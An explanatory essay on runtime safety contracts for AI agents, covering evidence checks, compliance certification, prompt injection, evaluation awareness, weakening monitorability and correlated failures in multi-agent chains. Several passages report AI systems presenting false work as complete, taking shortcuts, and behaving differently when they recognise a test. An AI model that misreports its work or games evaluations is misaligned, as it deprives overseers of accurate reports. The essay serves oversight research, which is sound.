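Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* that software should accept a task as complete only when the trace contains evidence that a program can check. They call evidence "hard" if a deterministic program can verify it without trusting anything the model wrote, and "soft" otherwise. The refund agent's message "I have refunded 120 euros" is soft evidence, while a transaction number that the shop can look up at the payment service is hard.

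Each entry in the trace also contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the hash before it. If someone changes an entry later, the hashes no longer match, but this check doesn't catch an entry that was false when it was recorded.

Ng and colleagues collected 32 cases in which an AI system presented false or harmful work as correct or complete. In one, a lawyer submitted a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. A database lookup would have shown that the decisions did not exist. Ng and colleagues also examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded tool outputs, but only two, GitHub's Copilot coding agent and the OSWorld benchmark, required evidence before accepting a result. Most of the others collected useful evidence but left the user to check it.

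Hard evidence proves only what the check covers. A database can confirm that a court decision exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. Similarly, a program change that secretly sends data to an attacker can pass every test if none of them checks for the leak, contrary to Ng and colleagues' claim that an agent can't produce a valid test run for such a change. They acknowledge that unreliable tests lead to wrong decisions and that open-ended tasks may have no checkable standard. For those tasks, they would require human approval for actions with lasting effects.

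### What the contract leaves out

Even a perfect monitor checks only the rules it has. Bhardwaj warns that a contract with a few shallow rules, such as a limit on the length of replies, can produce high scores and a false sense of security.

ABC's reliability index combines compliance, drift and recovery into one number between 0 and 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.949 under the full contract and 0.975 when Bhardwaj removed all the rules. The other three models in this comparison also scored higher without the rules. Bhardwaj explains that an agent can't violate rules that don't exist, so the higher score doesn't mean better behaviour.

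Easy rules have a similar effect. Suppose the refund agent breaks one of its four soft rules in every reply. Its soft score is 0.75, which fails if δ = 0.1. If the shop adds 16 rules that every agent follows, such as "the reply is not empty", the score rises to 0.95 and the agent passes. A compliance figure therefore means little without the list of rules.

For tool calls, the shop can reduce the risk by forbidding everything the contract doesn't explicitly allow. If the shop forgets to allow a legitimate action, the monitor blocks it, and somebody will probably complain. This doesn't work for replies, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

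Software can help write the rules. Cartagena and Teixeira mention ToolGuards, which turns policy documents into code that checks tool calls. In the tests of AgentSpec and Agent-C, language models did this kind of translation well when given a precise policy and badly when given a vague instruction. Even a correct translation reproduces any gaps in the policy. Bhardwaj leaves automatically deriving ABC contracts from regulations or observed behaviour to future work.

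Rules learned from an agent's usual behaviour also reflect its bad habits. AgentTrust infers normal tool use from the calls an agent makes on suitable requests, then uses a language model to check whether each tool fits the agent's declared skills. Red Hat notes that this becomes difficult with dozens of tools, since the test requests may never trigger some legitimate ones.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests using monitoring to find omissions in a contract. The shop needs a random sample of passed sessions to check its detector, and it can use the same sample to look for omissions. A person reading the sample could notice two refunds of 150 euros for the same order, even though both passed every test.

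## Does compliance in testing carry over to deployment?

A compliance figure from testing applies to deployment only if test and deployment sessions come from the same distribution. A flawless run of 299 sessions supports p ≥ 0.99 for sessions like those 299. Compliance in deployment may fall if customers ask for different things, the provider updates the model or somebody attacks the agent. It may also be lower from the start if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. The main exception is rules that a monitor enforces by blocking calls.

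### Different customers

In the earlier example, the refund agent's p fell from 0.994 to 0.979 when the share of pushy customers grew from 5% to 20%. For any share w, it is:

`p = (1 − w) × 0.999 + w × 0.90 = 0.999 − 0.099w`

The agent therefore misses a target of 0.99 when w exceeds 9.1%. When w is 20%, about 21 sessions per 1,000 contain a violation, compared with 6 at the start.

A test with the old mix gives little warning of this, because only about 15 of its 299 sessions involve pushy customers. An agent that always complies with ordinary customers but complies with pushy ones only 82% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through those 15 sessions without a violation. A flawless run therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only compliance rates below about 82% with pushy customers. With 20% pushy customers, this agent's p is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.964, so the same flawless run supports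 0.99 for the old mix but only 0.964 for the new one.

New types of request are a bigger problem. If 15% of sessions are in a language that the tests never included, the shop doesn't know how often the agent complies in them, and the old result guarantees an overall compliance rate of only 0.85 × 0.99 = 0.84.

### A different model

A certificate in the sequel to ABC covers only the model versions it names, so an upgrade invalidates it. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against software that silently carries a certificate over to a new version. They also acknowledge that they can't say how quickly a certificate loses its value as conditions change. Their experiments ran within about four hours on one day, and they list a change on the provider's side during that time as a possible source of error.

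*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a new version can matter. It tests a narrower kind of contract than ABC's. A tool gives the agent a value, such as a temporary download link, and the agent has to use it unchanged before it expires. For the refund agent, this could be an approval code that is valid for ten minutes. A program checks both conditions, using a simulated clock and a digital fingerprint of the value. Each of the 38 models attempted 33 tasks three times.

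GPT-4o succeeded in 23% of its 99 runs, GPT-5 in 71%, GPT-5.1 in 49% and GPT-5.2 in 75%. Wang, He and colleagues say the last three share a base model, and therefore attribute the differences between them to later training. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only four more runs than GPT-5, which could be chance, but GPT-5.1 succeeded in 22 fewer. Most of GPT-5.1's additional failures came from altered or missing values, not from missed deadlines.

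An upgrade can also improve an agent's average score while making it worse at one task. For example, one task requires the agent to wait after receiving a slow-down message from a service. GPT-4o scored 0.80 on this task, while GPT-5 scored 0 despite being far better overall. Anyone who checked only the overall success rate would have missed this decline.

These models are several versions old, and the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent breaks rules like the shop's. A garbled approval code usually makes a payment fail, which is inconvenient but safer than an unapproved payment. The results still show that a newer model can be less reliable than the one it replaces, so the shop can't assume that the old version's certified lower bound holds for the new one.

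### Somebody who wants a violation

ABC's p is an average over sessions. An attacker doesn't draw a message at random from what customers usually write, but looks for one that works. A guarantee against attackers therefore has to hold for every input x:

`average case: sum over all x of (share of x) × P[agent complies on x] ≥ p`

`worst case: P[agent complies on x] ≥ p for every permitted x`

Suppose a certain message makes the refund agent skip the lookup half the time. If one customer in a million happens to write it, the average p falls by 0.0000005, too little for a test to detect. But someone who knows the message can send it every time, and p is 0.5 for their sessions. Even a weak attack may be enough if the attacker can repeat it. A message that works 2% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of working at least once in 50 independent attempts.

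Hampus and Nyberg's contracts require the worst-case version, which testers can't establish for a language model by sampling. But testers can disprove a claim by playing the attacker. If they find a message that succeeds half the time, the worst-case p is at most 0.5. If they find nothing, they know only that the attacks they tried didn't work.

Attackers can target an agent through any text it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an email or a web page, which is known as prompt injection. In ContrAgent's test with recorded attacks of this kind, 11% still succeeded against GPT-4o. The UK government reported in December 2025 that every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested was still vulnerable to some way around its safeguards. Between model generations, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general bypass had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several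 hours. A company should still expect a determined attacker to find one.

### An agent that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to notice that it is being tested. OpenAI states in a post on its alignment research site that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

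Anthropic measures evaluation awareness from a model's internal activity and its written output. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that treating it as a test shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, takes these figures from Anthropic's system card and objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. A certificate based on test behaviour will be too optimistic if the model becomes more careful when it notices a test, and too pessimistic if it becomes careless because nothing real is at stake.

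The evidence is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

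By contrast, OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it examined did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. It looked at long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct.

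The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line mentioned the benchmark's purpose as well as its existence. An effect in either direction is a problem for the shop's test, because the measured figure depends on what the agent believes about the session.

More test sessions don't solve this. Let r be the share of test sessions that the agent recognises, a its probability of complying in those, and b its probability of complying in the others. The test then measures:

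`measured p = r × a + (1 − r) × b`

With r = 0.9, a = 0.999 and b = 0.95, this is 0.994. If the agent never mistakes a real customer for a test, its p in deployment is b, or 0.95. After 30,000 test sessions, the shop would know the test figure to within about 0.001, but that figure would still be more than four percentage points too high for deployment. Running more tests would not reduce this error, because it comes from the difference between tests and real sessions.

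Reducing the difference between testing and deployment could help. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three approaches: test environments that resemble deployment, training data with less information about evaluations, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. The shop can do the first fairly easily by replaying anonymised customer requests with a copy of its real tools.

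### Testing again and watching real sessions

An agent can be recertified whenever its model changes. At 299 sessions per update, this is practical for a refund agent, but repeated testing increases the chance of a false pass. An agent whose compliance rate is always just below 0.99 has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 46% chance of passing at least one of twelve monthly tests. Evidence of problems between tests can also be a reason to reassess an agent. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

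If the mix of requests changes, the shop may not need new tests. If it has measured p separately for each type of customer, it can multiply each figure by that type's new share and add the results, as in the formula for w. A better option is to run 299 sessions with each type, or 598 in total. If both runs are flawless, the shop can claim at least 0.99 for both types and therefore for any mix of them. It doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because an agent that falls short on either type has less than a 5% chance of passing that type's test. The refund agent, at 0.90 with pushy customers, would almost certainly fail, and the shop would learn where the problem is. But weighting works only for types that the shop has identified and tested. It doesn't help with a new language, an attacker or an agent that recognises tests.

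Real sessions have none of these gaps, because they involve the current customers and the current model, with no artificial scenario for the agent to recognise. UK AISI's *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026) describes how monitoring during deployment can detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, then trigger automatic safeguards or human review. The shop can also feed the verdicts from real sessions into the betting account used to withdraw a certificate when reliability falls.

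However, customers experience the violations before the shop has counted enough of them to detect the drop in compliance. Suppose the share of pushy customers jumps to 20%, so that p falls to 0.979. Even with the best bet size, an account that bets against p ≥ 0.99 needs about 700 sessions on average to reach a wealth of 20, and about 15 of those sessions will contain a violation. A shop with 1,000 sessions a day would find out within a day, but one with 50 a day would need two weeks.

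Monitors also have to notice violations, and this may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used the AI Security Institute's tests of new models to track the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. This matters most when the monitor is another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. It matters less for a program that compares a refund with a 200-euro limit, because the program doesn't need to understand the agent.

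### Contracts that weaken gradually

In the engineering tradition, a broken assumption releases a component from its guarantee altogether. If the shop's contract assumes that at most 5% of customers are pushy, a share of 6% would leave it with no guarantee at all. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose "robust" contracts instead, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee at most in proportion. If ε measures how far reality is from the assumption, and L is a constant, the guarantee becomes:

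`P[guarantee holds] ≥ p − L × ε`

The refund agent fits this form. Each additional percentage point of pushy customers lowers compliance by 0.099 percentage points, so L is 0.099. At 20% pushy customers, ε is 0.15 and the guarantee is 0.994 − 0.099 × 0.15 = 0.979, as before.

This works because a share of customers is a number. The distance ε is much harder to define for most assumptions about a language model's input, because they concern meaning. "Refund order 4711" and "Don't refund order 4711" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while two requests with no word in common can mean the same thing. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet supplied a suitable measure. They see ABC's treatment of soft violations as a first step towards gradual weakening. But ABC's tolerance δ applies to the agent's obligations, and its preconditions still either hold or fail.

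### The three-layer proposal

Robust contracts are one part of a larger proposal. In a May 2026 position paper, Bensalem and colleagues argue that a safe agent needs at least three separately certified layers of checks, because the necessary information arrives at three different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

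| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan matches the instruction and the rules | Rejects a plan that enters a room during a rest period |
| Operational | Once the sensors have reported | Whether current conditions are within the certified range | Cancels the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
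| Functional | Continuously while the robot moves | Speed, force and distance | Stops when a resident steps into the corridor |

Each layer has its own contract, and the guarantee of one layer is the assumption of the next. Lower layers also report problems to higher ones. For example, when rearranged furniture blocks the way in Room 18, the functional layer reports it, and the user layer can have the plan revised.

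The argument that fewer than three layers can't work is partly a matter of definition, because Bensalem and colleagues count a single program that makes all three checks at the right times as three layers with hidden boundaries. An ABC monitor that tests the current state at every step could be such a program. Their better argument is that explicit boundaries let an auditor measure how reliable each layer is. For the refund agent, the operational layer might check that the order database is up and that the shop's policy applies in the customer's country. The functional layer has less to do, since there is no movement to control.

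The robot is safe if all three guarantees hold. Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities of the user, operational and functional guarantees. Bensalem and colleagues give four formulas, depending on what is known:

`B1: P[safe] ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2`

`B2: P[safe] ≥ B1 + sum of P[both fail] over the three pairs of layers`

`B3: P[safe] = 1 − P[at least one layer fails]`

`B4: P[safe] = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU`

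In B4, p_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds when the user guarantee does, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds when both others do. None of the formulas requires the layers to fail independently. For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues set the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of cases, and all three in 0.4%.

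| Formula | Published value | Check |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0.770 | Correct lower bound |
| B2 | 0.830 | Too high: above the exact value |
| B3 | 0.826 | Exact for these numbers |
| B4 | 0.857 | Should equal B3 |

B2 isn't a lower bound, because it is too high by exactly the 0.4% of cases in which all three layers fail. B1 subtracts each layer's failure rate, so it subtracts those cases three times. B2 adds them back three times, once for each pair, and so counts them as safe. A valid bound adds back only two of the three pairs, which gives 0.770 + 0.04 = 0.810.

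B3 and B4 are both exact formulas for the same probability, so they should give the same result. They differ by three percentage points because the inputs for B4, 0.94 and 0.96, are inconsistent with the other assumptions. The stated rates of joint failure imply 0.916 for p_O|U and 0.949 for p_F|OU, and with those inputs B4 also gives 0.826. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same mistake in a real certificate would overstate safety. To avoid it, a company has to estimate all the inputs from the same sessions.

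Even 0.857 would mean about one run in seven is unsafe. To guarantee 0.99 with B1, the failure rates of the three layers must total at most 1%, or about 0.33% each if split equally. The value of 0.90 for the operational layer also assumes that nobody is attacking. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which language models without a special checker missed 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, and 71% when the requests were adversarial.

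The paper acknowledges gaps in its approach and calls its formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". After a change of model, a company would have to estimate every probability again. The uncertainties of the layers add up, and an error of four points in p_O|U changes the result of B4 by almost four points. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness can affect them all. No theory yet covers the trade-off between safety and usefulness, so a layer that blocks every action would count as perfectly safe.

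Each step an agent takes depends on the ones before it, which Bensalem and colleagues consider a further obstacle because the standard formulas require independent data. Counting each session as a single result reduces this problem for the company, since steps within a session can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the sessions themselves are independent. The formulas also allow the same instruction to lead to different plans on different days, because that is ordinary randomness.

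### Limits that hold regardless of the agent

The rule against unapproved refunds above 200 euros holds through all of these changes, as long as every payment call still passes through a monitor that applies the rule correctly, has accurate data and fails closed. Pushy customers or a worse model may cause the agent to propose more forbidden payments, but the monitor denies each of them. Because the guarantee is worst-case, it also covers an attacker who controls every word the agent reads. It holds whether or not the agent thinks it is being tested, because the monitor applies the same check to every call.

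Changes to the shop's own systems are more dangerous for this rule than changes to the agent. The monitor might not check calls to a new tool that pays out store credit. If the shop expands to Sweden and the monitor ignores the currency, the limit there becomes 200 kronor, about 18 euros, and customers will wait for approvals they don't need. An attacker could also persuade a staff member to approve a false claim. The shop should repeat its checks whenever the tools or data change. This takes little computation, because the shop can send a few forbidden calls straight to the monitor without running the language model.

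Hard rules that depend on a judgement of meaning don't have this protection. A scanner for personal data may work well on last year's replies but miss a format that a new model uses more often, or one that an attacker has asked for. Blocking also doesn't ensure that the agent stays useful. After an upgrade, the refund agent might keep proposing the same forbidden payment instead of asking for approval. The shop's money would be safe, but the customer would never get the 260 euros, so the shop still has to remeasure the share of tasks completed for every new model.

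## Do guarantees for single agents carry over to groups?

Guarantees for single agents carry over to a group only if the agents' contracts are compatible, and the combined probability depends on how often the agents fail on the same tasks. Shared failures make the group more reliable than the product of the agents' probabilities if every agent has to comply, but they make the group less reliable if one agent is a backup for another.

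### When two contracts fit together

Suppose the shop divides the refund agent's work between two agents. An investigator reads the customer's request, looks up the order and works out the amount. A payer then gets approval where necessary and pays. Bhardwaj gives four conditions under which this chain keeps a combined contract whenever each agent keeps its own:

- **Matching interfaces:** the investigator's output has the form the payer expects, such as an order number and an amount in euros.
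- **Discharged preconditions:** the investigator's final state, together with a test on the handoff, guarantees the payer's preconditions.
- **Consistent rules:** the payer's contract forbids no action that the investigator's contract allows.
- **Harmless recovery:** after the monitor has corrected the investigator, the state still meets the payer's preconditions.

Because ABC contracts don't state what an agent must achieve, an investigator that never finds the order can still comply with its contract. The shop therefore has to check at the handoff that the lookup succeeded, before the payer starts.

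The condition on rules is too strict for many sensible designs. Suppose a third agent writes the confirmation email after the payment and has no permission to pay refunds. Giving each agent only the tools it needs is good practice, but the condition fails because the payer's contract allows an action that the writer's contract forbids. This happens because the combined contract applies every rule to the whole chain. Attaching each rule to a particular agent would avoid the problem.

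Read literally, the condition on recovery also fails whenever the monitor corrects the investigator before the lookup, because the payer's preconditions can't hold yet. The condition should apply only to the state at the handoff. AgentAssert, the library that implements ABC, checks none of these conditions, so whoever combines the contracts has to check them.

### Multiplying the probabilities

If agents comply only with some probability, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition, conditional independence. Once the handoff is good, the payer's chance of complying must not depend on what happened inside the investigator. The chain's guarantee is then:

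`P[chain complies] ≥ p_A × p_B × p_h`

Here p_A and p_B are the two agents' compliance probabilities, and p_h is the probability that the handoff succeeds. In Bhardwaj's example, five agents each comply with probability 0.95, and each of the four handoffs succeeds with probability 0.98. The product is 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.714.

The chain also has a guarantee that needs no assumption about dependence, the same lower bound as for the steps of a session:

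`1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67`

Assuming independence raises the guaranteed probability by only about four percentage points here. Without that assumption, the guarantee soon becomes useless as agents get less reliable. For four agents with a reliability of 0.75 each, the guaranteed probability is 0 even if every handoff succeeds.

### 18,000 missions with two agents

In the sequel to ABC, Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often agents fail together. They fixed their hypotheses, sample sizes and analysis before collecting the main data, although they recorded the plan only in their own code repository. In every mission, an agent running on Mistral Small passed its work to a second agent, which ran on the same model, on the smaller Ministral 8B from the same company, or on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

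Each pair completed 6,000 retail and financial missions, scored by code. The table compares the observed results with those expected if the agents failed independently.

| Second agent's model | First fails | Second fails | Both fail: expected → observed | Both comply: expected → observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% → 36.3% | 38.1% → 59.7% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% → 38.2% | 29.9% → 48.1% |
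| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% → 33.1% | 39.2% → 58.3% |

With the same model, both agents failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one did.

The direction of the error follows from two formulas, in which c is the covariance, a measure of how strongly the two results go together:

`P[both comply] = p_A × p_B + c`

`P[both fail] = (1 − p_A) × (1 − p_B) + c`

The same c appears in both. For the two copies of Mistral Small it is about 0.216. In a chain, where both agents must comply, a positive c means the product underestimates the compliance rate. Here the product is 38.1%, but the observed rate was 59.7%. For a backup, which fails only if both agents fail, the product underestimates the failure rate. With these agents, it gives a failure rate of about one mission in seven, when the actual rate would be more than one in three.

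Bhardwaj's first paper warned that multiplying the agents' individual compliance probabilities gives an "optimistic" result for chains of agents on a shared model, although a remark in its appendix gets the direction of the error right. The sequel proves that the warning was wrong for positively correlated pairs, yet still advises against multiplying for these chains because joint failures are common. But a single failure is enough to spoil a chain's result, so joint failures are the wrong thing to count.

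With three or more agents, multiplying their individual compliance rates can overestimate how often they all comply, even if every pair is positively correlated. Suppose each of three agents complies in 60% of missions, and both agents in any pair comply in 37%, slightly above the 36% expected under independence. Multiplying the three individual rates gives 21.6%, but the true figure could be as low as 14%.

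Correlated failures also make majority votes less reliable, though the effect is smaller than for backups. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider three copies of a model that each comply 61% of the time, where the vote succeeds if at least two comply. If the copies failed independently, the vote would fail in 33.8% of missions. With the measured correlation between pairs, a plausible figure is about 37%. A single agent fails in 39% of missions, so voting lowers the failure rate by about two percentage points instead of five.

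### What the second agent's probability refers to

The main experiment rejects plain independence, but it doesn't test Bhardwaj's fifth condition, which concerns only good handoffs. The second copy of Mistral Small complied in 98.6% of missions when the first copy complied, but in 8.0% when the first failed. Multiplying the first agent's overall rate by the second's rate after good work gives 0.606 × 0.986 = 0.597, which matches the observed result.

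This doesn't require independence, because it follows from the definition of conditional probability. Bhardwaj's original proof also defines p_B as the probability of complying after a correct handoff. The 38.1% figure came from using the second agent's overall rate of 62.9%, which includes missions in which it received bad work. The shop can avoid the problem by testing the payer on the investigator's real output and counting the sessions with good handoffs separately.

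A smaller experiment suggests that many failures in the main test passed from one agent to the next. As the second agent, Mistral Small failed in 37.2% of missions when it followed another copy of itself, but in 5.9% when it followed Grok 4.5, which failed in only 1.7%.

Bad handoffs can't be the whole explanation, though. In another arrangement, two copies of Mistral Small each attempted every mission without seeing the other's work. In about 84% of the missions where at least one copy failed, both did.

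### Shared weaknesses or hard tasks?

Replacing one copy with a different model weakened the association between failures in all three arrangements that Bhardwaj and colleagues tested, though the size of the reduction depends on the measure. In the main experiment, joint failures were 21.6 percentage points more frequent than independence would predict with copies of the same model, and 19.1 points more frequent with models from different companies, so almost nine tenths of the excess remained.

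The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails after the first fails, divided by the odds that it fails after the first succeeds. It fell much further, from about 784 to 107, but 107 is still a very strong association for two models from different companies.

Hard tasks could explain most of it. Suppose 36% of missions are hard and each agent fails 95% of them, while it fails only 5% of the easy ones. Suppose also that the agents fail independently within each group. Each agent then fails in 37.4% of all missions, and both fail in:

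`0.36 × 0.95² + 0.64 × 0.05² ≈ 32.7%`

Assuming independence across all missions would give 14.0%. These figures are close to the 33.1% and 14.0% for models from different companies, although the imaginary agents share no weakness except that the same tasks are hard for them. The real agents were connected by a handoff, so bad input could produce the same pattern.

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite a study by McDonnell and colleagues with a similar result. Its three agents used conventional machine learning, including a random forest and a nearest-neighbour model, and their joint error rate was still 3.53 times what it would have been if their errors were independent.

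Comparing models' wrong answers can help separate the explanations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated relationship, did so on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Difficulty explains why both would miss a question, but it doesn't explain well why they would agree so closely on the wrong answer. Using models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

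*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation is probably unavoidable. If three forecasters all give a toss-up a 50% chance, their errors are the same size whatever happens.

If two agents share a weakness, replacing one of the models should help. But if some refund cases are hard for every available model, a second model adds little, and the shop needs a program or a person to check those cases.

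Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that using models from different companies would reduce joint failures more than using different models from the same company, but they found no consistent effect. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because they tried only one replacement of each kind, and Ministral 8B was also the weaker model. All the models in the main experiment were small, so the association may be stronger or weaker for leading models.

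### A bound from partial measurements

A company can get a tighter bound than the assumption-free one by measuring how often pairs of agents comply on the same missions. Suppose three agents each comply in 90 of 100 missions, and both agents in each pair comply in 85. Based on the individual rates alone, all three could comply in as few as 70 missions or as many as 90. The pair rates narrow this range to between 80 and 85.

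The first agent complies in 90 missions. The second agent fails in 5 of these and the third fails in 5, so all three comply in at least 80. The maximum is 85 because all three can't comply more often than any two of them. The table shows one way to reach each extreme.

| Result in 100 missions | Fewest joint successes | Most joint successes |
|---|---|---|
| All three comply | 80 | 85 |
| Exactly two comply | 15 | 0 |
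| Exactly one complies | 0 | 15 |
| None complies | 5 | 0 |

Both columns fit all the measured rates, so no method could narrow the range without more information. Multiplying 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 gives 72.9%, which is outside the range.

Bhardwaj and colleagues automate this reasoning with a linear program, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of each possible combination of successes and failures, which must add up to 1 and agree with the measured rates. Because those rates come from a limited sample, the program uses an exact binomial interval for each one instead of a single number, with a total error of 5% across all intervals. The certificate is the lowest probability of joint success that meets these constraints.

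Four copies of Mistral Small worked on the same 717 missions, and all four complied in 53.28% of them. The method used the compliance rates for each copy and each pair to certify a lower bound of 24.55% on this joint rate. Adding the rates for each group of three raised the bound to 41.16%.

Sampling error accounts for most of the remaining gap. If the measured rates were exact, the rates for single agents and pairs would narrow the answer to between 0.508 and 0.557, and the rates for groups of three would narrow it further, to between 0.527 and 0.534.

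All four agents in this example worked on the same missions, so one can count their joint successes directly instead of using the linear program. The exact binomial bound for that count is about 0.50. The linear program is useful when a company has tested smaller groups but never the whole system. However, it becomes impractical for large systems because the number of combinations doubles with each agent, from 16 for four agents to about a quadrillion for fifty.

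### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

A company could instead fit a model of how the agents' failures are related. A common model assumes that one hidden factor, such as a task's difficulty, affects all the agents and follows a bell curve. The company would estimate the strength of this factor from the rates for single agents and pairs, then calculate how often all the agents comply.

Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which the fitted model can overestimate how often a whole group complies. Three simulated agents each comply in 60% of missions, and both agents in each pair comply in 46.5%. Under the fitted model, all three comply in 39.2% of missions. But under a different set of probabilities with the same single and pair rates, all three comply in only 33.0%.

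More missions narrow the confidence interval around the model's wrong estimate, but they don't move the estimate towards 33.0%. A 95% lower bound should be below the true value in at least 95% of simulations. In 200 simulations at each sample size, the fitted model's bound was below the true value in 36% with 250 missions, 7% with 500, 3% with 1,000 and 1% with 2,000. The floor from the linear program was below it in every simulation.

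Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the alternative probabilities to be as unfavourable as possible, so the test doesn't show how wrong such models usually are. When the simulated data followed the bell-curve model, the model's bound worked as intended. The rates for single agents and pairs aren't enough to tell whether data follow this model, but running all three agents on the same missions would be.

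### The Accountability Horizon

A bound on how often a group fails doesn't determine who is responsible for a failure. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that for some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. They consider ABC's contracts useful below a certain level of autonomy, but insufficient above it if the contracts cover only individual agents.

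Their theorem concerns feedback loops that include at least one person and one AI agent. In the shop, the investigator might propose refunds, the payer carry them out, and a human reviewer comment on the results. The investigator would then adjust its proposals. Each AI agent in the loop has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of its actions that its supervisor wouldn't approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the information in its beliefs that can't be inferred from the supervisor's beliefs. Multiplying the two gives the agent's compound autonomy, and Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops.

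Tibebu and Shemtaga then set four requirements for dividing responsibility for any type of outcome:

- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome bear responsibility.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability with which they could foresee the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches a chosen minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

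If n is the number of members in the smallest loop, the theorem states that no division can meet all four requirements when:

`Λ > 1 − 1/n`

The proof uses an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so only they can bear responsibility for it. By a lemma, no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, so their shares of responsibility add up to at most n × (1 − Λ). Above the threshold, this total is less than 1, so completeness fails.

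For the shop's loop of three, the threshold is 0.667. If both AI agents have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.8, Λ is 0.72. Each member can bear at most 28% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 16% with nobody. In an invented example with trading agents, Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate a Λ of 0.621, just below the threshold. The theorem doesn't apply at any level of autonomy if there is no feedback loop, for instance when officials review an AI system's drafts and the system never reacts to the review.

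### Does the theorem hold?

The final addition is correct, but the lemma on foreseeability is not. An agent's results can be easy to foresee even when the agent itself is hard to predict. Suppose the reviewer doesn't understand the payer's reasoning but knows from the payer's record that it pays the wrong amount in 90% of sessions. The reviewer can then foresee a wrong payment with a probability of 0.9, but the lemma caps this probability at 0.28. The derivation in the appendix includes a term for how common the outcome is, but the final bound omits it without explanation.

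The foreseeability requirement also causes trouble when no AI is involved. A driver who reads a text at the wheel might have a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash on that trip. If the driver crashes, the requirement limits their share of responsibility to 0.1%. Courts ask whether a reasonable person should have foreseen the risk of such an accident, and don't normally treat its probability as an upper limit on blame.

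The same example contradicts the claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof of that claim requires the members' probabilities of foreseeing the outcome to add up to at least 1. They justify this requirement with a legal principle about listing all the causes of a harm, but a rare event is still unlikely when all its causes are listed.

The proof also excludes people outside the loop from responsibility too easily. Its reasoning is that an outsider's action can't affect the outcome because it leaves the members' rules unchanged. But a manager who raises the limit for unapproved refunds from 200 to 2,000 euros changes which refunds the payer makes without changing its rule, "pay if the amount is within the limit". The manager could therefore bear some of the responsibility.

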